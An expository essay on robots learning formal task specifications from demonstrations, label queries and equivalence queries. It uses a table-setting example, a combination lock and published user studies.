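Even a helpful teacher who knows the alternatives cannot convey every specification through demonstrations alone. A courier with a limit of five stops can demonstrate five, and the learner can take this as the maximum. But a courier without a limit cannot demonstrate that, because the learner could take any number of stops as the maximum. The teacher and learner would have to agree on some other signal in advance.

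### The strictest formula of a given size

A learner can also prefer strict hypotheses without modelling the teacher. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* because examples of unacceptable behaviour can be hard to obtain. For instance, it would be wrong to let a self-driving car hit a pedestrian to give the learner an example.

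Programs that learn formulas usually look for the shortest one that fits the examples. This works when some examples show unacceptable behaviour, because the formula has to exclude them. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that when all the examples are acceptable, the shortest formula is "true". A program that looks only for simplicity will therefore choose this single symbol, which accepts every behaviour.

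A preference for strictness alone fails in the opposite way, because the strictest hypothesis accepts only the demonstrations that the learner has already seen. Roy and colleagues combine the two preferences. Their learner looks for a formula that meets three conditions:

1. It accepts every demonstration.
2. Its size is at most n, where size means the number of distinct subformulas.
3. No other formula that meets the first two conditions accepts strictly fewer behaviours.

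The search starts with "true" and moves to stricter formulas until no stricter formula of the permitted size remains. Like the methods that infer more efficient routes, the algorithm guides its search with generated examples that it treats as unacceptable, but no teacher has confirmed them. More than one formula can meet the conditions, because two formulas may each reject something the other accepts, and the algorithm returns one of them.

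The size limit can determine which formula the learner returns. As written in the table-setting example, B has six distinct subformulas and A has ten. If these are the only candidates and the teacher demonstrates "plate, then bowl", the learner returns B if its limit is between six and nine and A if its limit is ten or more, regardless of which the teacher wants. Roy and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm of this kind could not overcome Gold's result, though it still produced a concise description of the examples. Such a description is useful for explaining what a system has done, but it may not match what a person would accept.

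### Five dinners and a habit

The cost of a wrong assumption is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the learner again starts with the beliefs from the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B, and the teacher then demonstrates "plate, then bowl" five times. Clause counting doubles the odds of A each time:

odds of A after n demonstrations = (0.3 / 0.7) × 2ⁿ

Over the five demonstrations, the learner's belief in A rises from 30% to 46%, 63%, 77%, 87% and 93%. If the teacher wants A, the learner has reached the right answer without asking anything. But a teacher who would accept the bowl alone, and who puts the plate down first only out of habit, would give the same five demonstrations. The learner would then be just as confident in A, but mistaken.

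The error is to treat each dinner as an independent choice. Shah and colleagues assume independence when they multiply the likelihoods of the demonstrations. If the teacher always does the same thing, the four dinners after the first provide no new information. The next table shows how much the conclusion depends on what the learner assumes a teacher who wants B would do. Every row uses the same demonstrations and starting beliefs.

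| Assumption about a teacher who wants B | Each dinner multiplies the odds of A by | Belief in A after five dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Always places the plate, then the bowl | 1 | 30% |
| Does so nine times in ten | 1.1 | 42% |
| Clause counting, with no specific model of the teacher | 2 | 93% |
| Picks one of the three acceptable behaviours at random | 3 | 99% |
| Tends to place fewer objects (each extra one makes a behaviour 2.7 times less likely) | 4.7 | 99.9% |
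| Always places as few objects as possible | no finite number, since B is refuted | 100% |

A learner could protect itself by allowing for the teacher's habits. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance that a teacher who wants B always places the plate and then the bowl. Such teachers account for 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 of its initial belief. Identical dinners can rule out the other teachers who want B, but not these, so the belief in A can approach but never exceed 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 81%. If the teacher's labels are reliable, asking once about "bowl only" would show whether the teacher wants A or B.

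Habits also appear in real demonstrations. Shah and colleagues recorded six people setting a table 71 times with up to eight objects. The correct specification required the large plate before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. With one prior, which favoured long sequences, the most probable formula also required the fork before the spoon. The task had no such rule, but only four of the 71 demonstrations departed from that order. Shah and colleagues had set the likelihood so that one violation would cancel about four demonstrations that fitted the formula, and four violations were too few to outweigh the other 67. With another prior, the correct formula was always among the five most probable.

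In the 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations may also explain why a simulated learner given only demonstrations became confident in wrong specifications. They compare this to confirmation bias.

These errors make the robot too strict. Shah and colleagues say that extra ordering rules over-constrain the task but don't cause incorrect behaviour, which is true as long as the robot can follow the extra rules. But if all the plates are in the dishwasher, a robot that believes A will conclude that it cannot set the table acceptably, even though the teacher would have accepted a bowl.

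### What a designer must be able to defend

A designer who relies on the size principle needs evidence that demonstrations vary roughly as the likelihood assumes. That assumption is more plausible for demonstrations from many people in different circumstances than for one person repeating a routine. But the 71 dinners show that even six people may share a preference that the task does not require.

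A learner can infer rules from a teacher's efficiency only if its cost function includes everything else the teacher cares about. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function because without one, it is unclear whether someone chose a route to obey a constraint or because they preferred it. The designer must also consider whether the teacher ever had a reason to break each rule. If the forbidden behaviour was never the easier option, its absence is weak evidence of a rule.

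The designer can make the assumption of an informative teacher more likely to hold by asking people to show the most different versions of the task they would accept, instead of asking them to perform it several times. A teacher who wants B might then think to leave out the plate. But the teacher still has to imagine the alternatives the learner is considering. If the learner limits the size of the formulas it considers, the designer needs a reason to believe that the true specification fits within the limit and that no stricter formula within the limit also fits the demonstrations.

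More demonstrations from the same teacher may not reveal that an assumption is wrong. If the teacher always places the plate first, the next dinner will look like the last one whether the teacher is following a rule or a habit. To tell which it is, the designer needs to know something about the teacher's reasons or find out how the teacher judges a table without a plate.

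## Which questions can prove a hypothesis wrong, and how many are needed?

Asking about a table without a plate would show whether the teacher follows a rule or a habit. That question is easy to find when A and B are the only candidate hypotheses, but a learner with a thousand needs a method for choosing its questions. A poor method can take a hundred times as many questions as a good one.

### The behaviours on which two hypotheses disagree

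Each hypothesis corresponds to the set of behaviours it accepts. The behaviours on which a hypothesis H disagrees with a rival R form what mathematicians call the symmetric difference of the two sets:

H Δ R = (accepted by H but not R) ∪ (accepted by R but not H)

A label query can falsify H exactly when the behaviour it asks about belongs to only one of H and R (that is, to H Δ R) for at least one rival R in the version space. For A and B, the only two such behaviours are "bowl only" and "bowl, then plate".

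A falsifying query can refute H, but its answer does so only if the behaviour it asks about lies in H Δ T, where T is the true specification. The learner doesn't know T, so it looks for behaviours on which H disagrees with rival hypotheses that might be T.

A program can find such a behaviour without checking every possible one. Roy and Huang's learner first looks through a pool of short behaviours. If none of them separates the two formulas, it builds behaviours one step at a time and keeps track of what each formula still requires. Applied to A and B, the step-by-step search would go as follows:

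- If the robot places the fork first, it has violated both formulas, so nothing it does next can separate them.
- If it places the plate first, both formulas now require the same thing, which is a bowl and no fork. The search can abandon this branch too.
- If it places the bowl first, it has violated A, while B requires only that no fork follows. The robot could stop here, so "bowl only" separates the two.

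If the search runs out of branches, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking the teacher anything.

### Students who tested only what they expected

People don't naturally look for questions of this kind. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates the puzzle about 2, 4, 6. Each student wrote down triples of numbers, with a reason for choosing each one, and Wason said whether the triple fitted his rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

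Only six students gave the correct rule, "increasing numbers", at their first attempt. Another 22 began with a wrong one, most often "increasing by 2", and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, and the 22 fewer than four. Wason also compared the triples with the reasons the students had written down. The ratio of triples that conflicted with a reason to triples that fitted one was 1.79 to 1 among the six and 0.24 to 1 among the 22.

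One 19-year-old announced that each number was two more than the last. When Wason told her this was wrong, she announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and then that one always added the same number. Until then, she had tried only evenly spaced triples. Next she tried 1, 4, 9, which fitted, and gave the correct rule.

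As Wason points out, only a triple that fits the true rule but not "increasing by 2" can prove the student's rule wrong. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 would not do so, because "increasing by 2" also predicts that answer. The courier's "no limit" is the reverse case, since only an unacceptable behaviour could refute it.

### Asking inside or outside the hypothesis

Klayman and Ha call the students' habit a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases that you expect to have the property in question, such as triples that you expect to fit the rule. Whether this can expose an error depends on how the hypothesis overlaps with the true rule. In the table below, the hypothesis is always "increasing by 2", while the true rule changes. A question is inside the hypothesis if its triple fits the hypothesis, and outside if it doesn't.

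| The hypothesis is | True rule | Can a question inside refute it? | Can a question outside refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| too permissive | consecutive even numbers | yes, 1, 3, 5 is unacceptable | no |
| too strict | increasing numbers | no | yes, 2, 4, 7 is acceptable |
| partly overlapping the truth | three even numbers | yes, 1, 3, 5 is unacceptable | yes, 4, 6, 2 is acceptable |
| exactly right | increasing by 2 | no | no |

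Wason chose a rule that put most of his students in the second row, where positive tests can't prove a hypothesis wrong. A learner that holds B when the teacher wants A is in the first row, where only positive tests can. In practice, the learner doesn't know which row it is in.

Klayman and Ha show that it can still make a reasonable guess. Suppose a fraction t of all behaviours is acceptable and the hypothesis accepts the same fraction. It then wrongly accepts exactly as many behaviours as it wrongly rejects. If acceptable behaviours are rare, the wrongly accepted ones belong to a small set and the wrongly rejected ones to a large set, so a random question inside the hypothesis is more likely to find an error:

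P(error | inside) = P(error | outside) × (1 − t) / t

In the dinner table example, suppose the teacher wants B, while the learner believes that the robot must never place the fork and must eventually place the plate. Each rule accepts three of the sixteen behaviours. The learner wrongly accepts one of its three, "plate only", and wrongly rejects one of the other thirteen, "bowl only". A question about a random behaviour that the learner accepts therefore has a 33% chance of exposing an error, compared with 8% for one that it rejects.

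The positive test strategy is therefore sensible when few behaviours are acceptable and the hypothesis is about the right size. It also suits a learner for which wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director who worries more about hiring incompetent people than about overlooking competent ones should check the people judged competent. The same would apply to a robot whose owner would rather it missed a permitted table setting than put the saucer on top of the cup.

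### Comparing the hypothesis with one rival

A learner with an explicit list of candidates doesn't have to choose at random. Roy and Huang's learner compares its hypothesis with one rival at a time:

1. Take the current hypothesis and choose a rival from the version space.
2. Find a behaviour on which they disagree. If there is none, discard the rival and choose another.
3. Ask the teacher to label the behaviour.
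4. If the label refutes the hypothesis, adopt the rival in its place.
5. Remove every candidate that disagrees with the label, and start again.

In one example, a user wants a delivery robot to follow every pickup with a delivery before its next pickup. The learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery comes at some point after every pickup, and a rival hypothesis is the correct rule. The learner shows the user a behaviour with two pickups in a row and then a delivery. The user rejects it, which refutes the learner's hypothesis, and the learner adopts the rival.

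Each question removes at least one candidate, but it may remove only one. Suppose a learner at the dinner table knows that the teacher bans the fork, and has seen "plate, then bowl". The rule may also require the bowl, require the plate, or forbid the bowl until the plate is down, in any combination. This gives eight formulas but only six distinct hypotheses, because the order condition already makes the plate compulsory:

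- no further requirement
- the bowl is compulsory (B)
- the plate is compulsory
- both are compulsory
- the plate is compulsory and must come before any bowl
- both are compulsory, and the plate must come first (A)

Suppose the learner holds hypothesis A and compares it with "no further requirement". The shortest behaviour that only one of them allows is an empty table. If the teacher calls this unacceptable, the learner has ruled out one candidate and still has five.

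### Splitting the candidates evenly

The learner can instead count how many candidates accept each behaviour before it asks.

| Question | Candidates that accept it | Candidates left after the less helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing placed | 1 of 6 | 5 |
| bowl only | 2 of 6 | 4 |
| plate only | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| bowl, then plate | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| plate, then bowl | 6 of 6 | 6 |

Asking about "plate only" leaves three candidates whichever answer the teacher gives. If the learner then asks about "bowl, then plate", one or two remain. If two remain, asking about "bowl only" separates them, so the learner needs at most three questions. If it asked about "nothing placed", "bowl only", "plate only" and "bowl, then plate" in that order, it might need all four.

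Roy and Huang combine this idea with rival comparison. In their "split" order, the learner finds a short behaviour on which each rival and the hypothesis disagree, then counts how many candidates accept it. The learner starts with the rival whose behaviour divides the version space most evenly.

When there are too many candidates to count, the learner can work with a sample. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, take two candidates that still fit the evidence and up to four behaviours, including one on which the candidates disagree. Their learner chooses the label query that leaves the fewest of these candidates in the worst case. (It can also ask the teacher to compare two behaviours, and uses its experience so far to decide which kind of question to ask.)

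Choosing the best next question at each step does not always produce the shortest sequence of questions, because a good first question can leave hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. But the number of possible sequences grows so quickly that planning the whole sequence is rarely practical.

### Asking where the answer is most uncertain

Counting treats every hypothesis as equally plausible. *Uncertainty sampling* instead weights each one by how strongly the learner currently believes it. For each behaviour, the learner adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses under which that behaviour is acceptable. The total is the probability p that the teacher will call the behaviour acceptable, and the learner asks about a behaviour whose p is closest to 0.5.

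In the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, the learner avoids calculating this for every behaviour by considering the possible outcomes, such as "violates A but satisfies B", and selecting the one with p closest to 0.5. It then plans a behaviour that leads to this outcome, and the robot performs it for the teacher. With beliefs of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B, p is 1 for "plate, then bowl", 0.7 for the two behaviours that satisfy only B, and 0 for all others, so the learner asks about one of the two behaviours with a p of 0.7.

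Entropy, measured in bits, shows how much the answer is worth:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain of the answer. For "bowl only" it is

H(0.7) = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits

"Plate, then bowl" is worth nothing, because the learner already knows that the teacher will accept it.

*Information gain* is how much the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the specification. If the teacher never makes mistakes, information gain equals the entropy of the answer, because each hypothesis then determines what the teacher will say. In this case the learner starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the rule is A or B, and the answer removes all of it.

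When the teacher is unreliable, some of the uncertainty about the answer comes from the teacher's mistakes, so the learner learns less about the rule from the answer. If the teacher mislabels one behaviour in ten at random, the information gain from "bowl only" falls to 0.46 bits, even though the answer is harder to predict.

### A confident mistake makes the right question look worthless

Uncertainty sampling relies on the learner's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the teacher wants B but demonstrates "plate, then bowl" five times out of habit. A learner that uses clause counting will then be 93% confident in A, as calculated earlier. It gives "bowl only" a 7% chance of being acceptable, so it expects to gain only 0.36 bits by asking about it, even though the answer would correct its mistake.

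The value rises from 0.88 bits to almost 1 bit after the first dinner, because the demonstration brings A and B closer to equal probability. It then drops to 0.95, 0.77, 0.55 and finally 0.36 bits. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the learner began asking questions after two demonstrations, when most of the value in this example still remains.

The 0.36 bits is an average over the two possible answers. The learner thinks it will probably hear "unacceptable", which would provide only 0.1 bits. The teacher would actually say "acceptable", which would provide −log₂ 0.068, or 3.9 bits.

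If A and B are the only candidates, the learner will still choose this question, since no other question is worth more. But if it also thinks there is a 50% chance that the teacher requires a napkin, it will ask about the napkin first, because that question is worth a full bit. If the designer has told the learner to interrupt the teacher only for questions worth at least half a bit, it would have asked about "bowl only" before the demonstrations but will not ask now.

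Counting candidates avoids this problem, because "bowl only" still eliminates one of the two candidates however confident the learner is. But the learner may then ask about rivals that the evidence has already made very unlikely. A designer who suspects that the demonstrations reflect habits could reserve a few questions for the strongest rival to the learner's hypothesis, even if those questions have a low estimated value.

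### Between 10 and 1,023 questions

Suppose the version space contains N hypotheses, no two equivalent, and one of them is correct. If the teacher answers accurately, the number of questions needed in the worst case has simple upper and lower limits.

A learner that starts with N hypotheses needs at most N − 1 falsifying queries, because each one removes at least one hypothesis until only one can remain. Roy and Huang prove this limit for their learner.

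A learner needs at least log₂ N questions, rounded up to a whole number, to be sure of telling N hypotheses apart, no matter how it chooses the questions. Each question has two possible answers, so q questions can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. If there are more hypotheses than sequences, at least two hypotheses must lead to the same answers, and the learner cannot tell them apart.

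With 1,024 hypotheses, the worst case therefore takes between 10 and 1,023 questions. For the six candidates at the dinner table, the limits are 3 and 5, and a learner that splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible with each question needs at most 3.

Where a task falls between these limits depends on its structure. A rule made of separate conditions can reach the lower limit. Suppose the teacher demonstrates a more elaborate dinner table that satisfies ten conditions, such as a folded napkin and a lit candle. The learner doesn't know which conditions are compulsory, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. It can show the teacher a table that breaks only one condition. That condition is optional if the teacher accepts the table and compulsory otherwise. Repeating this for each condition identifies the rule in ten questions.

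Drachsler-Cohen, Vechev and Yahav (2016), in *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples*, use this approach in a learner called SPEX, which starts with the strictest rule that fits the demonstration and compares it with a rival that is only slightly more permissive. They warn that a learner that picks rivals arbitrarily may need exponentially many questions where a linear number would be enough. Suppose the learner at the elaborate dinner compares the strictest rule with the rule that has no conditions. It could then ask about a table that breaks all ten conditions. If the teacher rejects this table, the learner eliminates only one of the 1,024 rules, because every other rule also rejects it.

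Sometimes the learner can't break one condition without breaking another. At the original table, leaving out the plate also breaks the condition that the plate must come before the bowl. SPEX would then look for the smallest set of questions that can replace the one that would have tested a single condition. Here the learner can ask about "bowl only", which keeps the bowl but breaks both conditions on the plate. If the teacher accepts it, the learner can drop both conditions. If the teacher rejects it, the plate is compulsory, but the learner still has to ask about "bowl, then plate" to find out whether the order matters.

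### A lock with ten switches

A combination lock shows the upper limit on how many questions are needed. Suppose the lock has ten switches, each either up or down, and exactly one of the 1,024 settings opens it. Each hypothesis is that a particular setting opens the lock. The learner asks a question by trying a setting and seeing whether the lock opens.

Each setting of the lock is acceptable under one hypothesis and unacceptable under all the others. If the lock stays shut, the learner can rule out only one hypothesis, so it may need as many as 1,023 questions and will need about 512 on average. The first attempt is expected to provide only 0.011 bits of information. No selection rule helps, because every untried setting divides the remaining hypotheses in the same uneven way.

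When someone who knows the combination opens the lock, the learner can reject the other 1,023 hypotheses at once. This one demonstration solves the problem and gives the learner 10 bits of information, because the teacher has already found the combination.

A learner can do better with both demonstrations and questions than with either alone. Suppose the learner doesn't know which switches are connected to anything. A demonstration shows one setting that works but not which switches matter. Even if the teacher opens the lock a hundred times with the same setting, any of the switches could still be unconnected. A learner that only asks questions may need at least 1,023 of them, since all ten switches might be connected. But once it has seen the lock open, it can flip one switch at a time and check whether the lock still opens, so one demonstration and ten questions are enough.

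In learning theory, the *teaching dimension* is the number of labelled examples that a teacher who knows the answer would need to single out the hardest hypothesis. It is one for the original lock, although a learner that has to find its own examples may need 1,023. If the lock might also be jammed, the teaching dimension rises to 1,024, because the teacher could prove a jam only by showing that all 1,024 settings fail.

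### When the teacher looks for the mistake

An equivalence query also makes the teacher do the searching, because the teacher must answer a wrong hypothesis with a *counterexample*, a behaviour that the hypothesis gets wrong. For the lock, the learner could propose that no setting opens it. The only counterexample is the setting that does, so the learner gets the combination from a single query.

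This works for any finite list if the learner may propose rules outside it. The learner can propose the majority vote, a rule that accepts whatever more than half of the remaining hypotheses accept. Any counterexample then rules out at least half of them, because they were wrong about that behaviour. With 1,024 hypotheses, ten counterexamples are always enough.

The best-known algorithm that combines equivalence queries with label queries is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns deterministic finite automata and works roughly as follows:

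1. Make a table with the beginnings of behaviours as rows and possible continuations as columns. Use label queries to fill in whether each combination is acceptable.
2. Treat two beginnings as the same state of the machine if their rows match.
3. If extending a beginning by one step leads to a row that is not yet in the table, add it and ask more label queries.
4. When no new rows appear and matching rows stay matched after every possible next step, build the machine and ask whether it is exactly right.
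5. If the teacher gives a counterexample, add its beginnings to the table and repeat.

For example, if the teacher wants A, an empty table and a table with a plate look alike at first because neither is acceptable as it stands. Adding a bowl makes the table with a plate acceptable but not the empty one, so they must be different states. Placing the bowl first and placing the fork first lead to the same state because no continuation can make either acceptable.

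Each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed. A machine with n states therefore needs at most n equivalence queries, including the one the teacher confirms. Machine A has four states, so the learner would need to propose at most four machines. Roy and Huang note that behaviour is less directly connected to the structure of a formula in temporal logic, so formulas need separate learning methods.

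These guarantees depend on a teacher who can judge a whole rule. Like Roy and Huang, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues doubt that users can always do this, and say that in many domains questions about a whole rule are complex, error-prone or impossible for users to understand.

### When can the learner stop?

A learner that uses only label queries can stop when all the remaining hypotheses are equivalent, because no falsifying queries are left. If the true specification was among the original hypotheses and the teacher answered correctly, the learner has identified it.

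The learner must check every rival before it can draw this conclusion. Roy and Huang test a quicker rule that compares the hypothesis with three rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. If all three are different ways of writing the hypothesis itself, the learner stops even when a rival further down the list would have exposed an error. The learner missed errors this way in some of their experiments.

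What counts as equivalent also depends on what the robot can do. In one of Roy and Huang's test environments, a simulated taxi, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are different formulas, but the taxi can't deliver anyone it hasn't picked up. Every behaviour the taxi can perform therefore satisfies both formulas or neither, so no label query can tell them apart.

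The assumption that the list contains the true specification is harder to check. Klayman and Ha observe that a final proof is possible only if there are finitely many cases and the tester examines all of them. At the dinner table, the learner could do this with sixteen labels, without assuming anything about the form of the rule. If the number of behaviours is unlimited, there is always another rule that agrees with every answer so far but differs on a behaviour the learner hasn't asked about.

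Learners usually consider simple rules first and move to more complex ones only if necessary. But the simplest rule that fits the answers may be wrong. Shah and colleagues (2023) therefore assume access to equivalence queries when they give guarantees for infinite sets of hypotheses. They add that in practice developers approximate these queries by testing and sampling.

Roy and Huang's version of this fixes the hypothesis and asks the teacher to label P new behaviours, drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If the hypothesis is wrong about more than a fraction ε of behaviours drawn this way, the chance that it passes all P tests is less than

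(1 − ε)^P ≤ e^(−εP)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk the designer will accept, gives ε = ln(1/δ) / P. With 60 tests and a 5% risk, ε is 5%, so a hypothesis that is wrong more than 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 60 tests.

A belief with a low error rate can still be seriously wrong. Suppose a learner believes that no setting opens the ten-switch lock, and tests this belief on 60 random settings. The belief is correct for 1,023 of the 1,024 settings, so it has a 94% chance of passing all 60 tests. But a robot that acts on this belief will never open the lock. To have a 95% chance of discovering the error, the learner would need about 3,070 random tests, three times the number of settings.

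## What happened when robots asked for labels?

In theory, a learner can find out from a few well-chosen questions what it could not learn from any number of demonstrations. Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, first in simulation and then with people teaching a real robot to set a table. In simulation, the learner that asked questions did better than the one that only watched. In their one direct comparison with human teachers, the learner that only watched did better.

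### Three ways to use the same number of behaviours

The simulated task is to visit waypoints and avoid threats, with at most five of each. At the start of each run, a program draws a true specification at random and generates two demonstrations that satisfy it. The learner then receives between one and six more behaviours in one of three ways:

- Active: the learner performs the behaviour whose acceptability it is least sure of, and a simulated teacher labels it.
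- Random: the learner chooses its actions at random, and the teacher labels the result.
- Batch: the teacher gives more demonstrations, and the learner asks nothing.

Shah and colleagues did 200 runs for each number of extra behaviours. In each run, all three learners started from the same two demonstrations, so any difference between them came from what they saw next.

To measure success, they compared the clauses of each hypothesis with those of the true specification:

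similarity = number of clauses in both / number of clauses in either

A learner's score is the average of its hypotheses' scores, weighted by its confidence in each. If the teacher wants B, a learner that is certain of A scores 2/3, because A has three clauses and shares two of them with B. The learner that became 93% confident in A after five habitual dinners would score 0.69. The measure is generous, because A accepts only one of the three behaviours that B accepts. It also treats missing and unnecessary clauses alike, so it can't show whether a learner ended up too permissive or too strict.

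Active and Batch ended up about equally confident, and both were more confident than Random. But Active's beliefs were closer to the truth than the other two learners' beliefs, and the gap widened as the learners saw more behaviours. Batch was therefore often confident in a specification that was partly wrong. Shah and colleagues tentatively attribute this to confirmation bias, but say the explanation needs further investigation.

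The Random learner also received labels, so labels alone do not explain Active's success. If there are five waypoints and five threats, a robot that moves at random has an even chance of heading for a threat on its first move. The resulting behaviour may count as unacceptable under nearly every candidate specification, in which case the teacher's "unacceptable" label rules out few of those candidates.

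In a preliminary version of the experiment, Shah and Shah included a fourth learner, which designed its questions by altering only the formula it currently rated most likely. Over 200 trials, it ended less confident than the Active learner, which used its whole range of beliefs.

Shah reports a larger difference in *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, a summary of his doctoral research. In simulation, the active learner was nearly certain of the true specification after eight executions, while a learner that relied on demonstrations struggled to do as well with as many as 50.

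The method may have distorted these results because the size principle assumes that the teacher chose the example, but the learner applies it even to behaviours that the robot chose. Suppose the robot performs "plate, then bowl" and the teacher calls it acceptable. Both A and B predict this answer, so it should leave the odds unchanged, yet clause counting doubles the odds of A. If the robot places the fork and the teacher calls that unacceptable, which both hypotheses also predict, the formula multiplies the odds of A by 6/7. This problem affects the Active learner less than the Random learner, because the Active learner looks for behaviours on which its hypotheses disagree.

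The simulation also made two assumptions that favour a learner that asks questions. The teacher never mislabelled anything, and it generated each demonstration independently, without considering what the learner still needed to see. People gave better demonstrations than this simulated teacher did.

### Demonstrations alone did better with human teachers

The paper has two versions, which report different user studies. In the earlier study, 18 people taught a robot arm to set a table with a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife. The hardware failed for three of them, leaving 15.

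Each participant taught the robot in all three ways, and the order varied between participants. They gave five demonstrations for Batch. For Active and Random, they gave two demonstrations and then labelled three of the robot's own attempts. The robot had to place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, but could place the fork and knife at any point.

Active again did better than Random, but Batch did better than Active. Batch had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for Active, a statistically significant difference. Batch was also more confident, and this time its confidence was justified.

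To find out why, Shah and colleagues repeated the simulation 15 times with the same table-setting rule and the same number of behaviours, and Batch did no worse than Active. Part of the explanation is therefore that asking helps more in some tasks than in others, and it had little advantage in this one.

The participants' comments suggest another part of the explanation. One participant said they deliberately showed the robot five different orders to make clear which parts of the order mattered, whereas the simulated teacher did not choose its demonstrations for that purpose.

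A count of the possible orders shows how much this can help. The fork and the knife can go anywhere, so 20 of the 120 ways to order the five objects are acceptable. A learner that considers rules about pairs of objects has to rule out unnecessary ones such as "fork before knife" or "dinner plate before fork". There are seven pairs whose order doesn't matter, and a careful teacher can show this with two demonstrations:

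1. fork, knife, dinner plate, small plate, bowl
2. dinner plate, small plate, bowl, knife, fork

Each of the seven pairs appears in both orders, so no unnecessary order rule fits everything the learner has seen. If the teacher instead picks each demonstration at random from the 20 acceptable orders, five demonstrations have only about a 32% chance of ruling out every unnecessary rule.

These participants were well placed to teach. From the final arrangement and the instruction not to pick up an object twice, they could work out which orders were required and which were optional. By contrast, someone who puts the plate down first out of habit may never have considered whether it is necessary. Because participants tried the methods in varying order, some had watched the robot ask questions before they gave their five demonstrations, which may have shown them what it tended to misunderstand.

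The study therefore supports the earlier point that demonstrations can be better than questions when the teacher knows what could vary and deliberately varies it. The demonstrations here were most useful for eliminating rules that were too strict, which acceptable examples can always do in principle.

Participants barely noticed the differences between the learners. They rated Active 9.00 out of 10 on average, Random 8.60 and Batch 9.06, and the differences between these ratings were not statistically significant. They had seen each robot set the table three times, and a cautious robot can set a table well while its beliefs are still partly wrong.

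### A second study without the comparison

The revised version, from November 2020, reports a study with 27 participants. Each gave two demonstrations and answered three questions. In the test runs that followed, the robot never set the table incorrectly.

The robot identified the exact rule less reliably. It ranked the true rule as most probable for 16 of the 27 participants, or 59%. This happened for 14 of 21 participants on one task and 2 of 6 on the other, though six people are too few to show that the second task was harder.

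The revised paper's introduction gives an average overall similarity of 0.86, while its results give a median of 0.83. An average and a median can differ, but 0.86 is also the average for the Active learner in the earlier study with 15 participants. It is probably left over from the earlier version, so 0.83 is the safer figure for the 27 participants.

The revised study shows that people can teach a robot this way with five executions. It had no group that taught by demonstration alone, so it doesn't show that the three questions helped more than three further demonstrations would have. The only evidence from people on that comparison comes from the earlier study, and it favours demonstrations.

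The earlier abstract claims that active learning identifies the specification to a "greater degree of similarity" than demonstrations alone. The revised abstract claims only "equivalent or greater similarity", and attributes this to the simulation. Neither study with people tests the hardest case for demonstrations, in which the learner's hypothesis is too permissive.

Labels can also be useful when the learner does not choose what gets labelled. Shah describes a system that learned to assess flight missions involving several aircraft from only 25 missions that an expert commander had labelled. Its later assessments agreed with the commander's more than 95% of the time, while widely used classifiers struggled to do better than chance.

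### Letting the robot choose what to ask for

Shah (2021), in *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, developed a robot that can request either a demonstration or a label. The robot estimates which would refine its beliefs more and asks for that. Shah explores several measures of information and simulated teachers who differ in how carefully they select examples, and reports that a robot with this choice can converge to the true specification even when the teacher does not pick informative demonstrations.

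The table below shows how such a choice could work, giving the expected information gain in bits. The learner again starts with a belief of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B, and it knows how the teacher behaves. A teacher who wants A always demonstrates "plate, then bowl", so only the habits of a teacher who wants B can change the figures.

| What a teacher who wants B would demonstrate | One demonstration | A label for "bowl only" |
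|---|---|---|
| Always "plate, then bowl" | 0 | 0.88 |
| One of the three acceptable behaviours at random | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| "Bowl only", to rule out A | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The label is worth the same in every row because the learner chooses the behaviour. The demonstration is worth as much only if the teacher chooses it to be informative.

For the combination lock whose switches might not all be connected, the robot should instead ask for a demonstration first, then labels. A fixed routine, such as Active's two demonstrations followed by questions, happens to suit this case but may use one more demonstration than the robot needs.

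A robot that misjudges its teacher can still make the wrong choice. If it mistakes a habitual teacher for an informative one, it will value a demonstration as highly as a label and may not ask for the label. Being able to ask for labels helps only if the robot remains uncertain enough about its teacher to do so.

The learner can also choose a situation and ask the teacher to demonstrate the correct behaviour in it. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey of learners that select their own data, describes methods that repeat this step. Researchers have used them for navigation, simulated driving and handling objects. The learner chooses situations using criteria such as its own uncertainty and disagreement among several candidate models.

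At the dinner table, the robot could ask, "How would you set the table if all the plates were in the dishwasher?" A teacher who wants B would put down the bowl, which refutes A. A teacher who wants A could not set the table acceptably and would have to say so. That answer is not a demonstration, because it tells the robot that the alternatives are unacceptable. A carefully chosen situation can therefore reveal what a teacher wants despite the teacher's habits, provided the teacher may answer that no option is acceptable.

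### Questions about one part of the task

A robot can't tell from a label for a whole behaviour which part was wrong. Suppose it places the fork, then the bowl, then the plate. A teacher who wants no fork, and wants the plate placed before the bowl, will reject the result, but the robot won't know whether the fork or the order was wrong. In 2018, Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum proposed a method in which a person divides the robot's trajectory into good and bad segments. Here the teacher could mark both the fork and the early bowl as bad, so the robot would learn two things from one question. This is more work for the teacher, and when a rule is about order, it may be unclear whether the bowl came too early or the plate too late.

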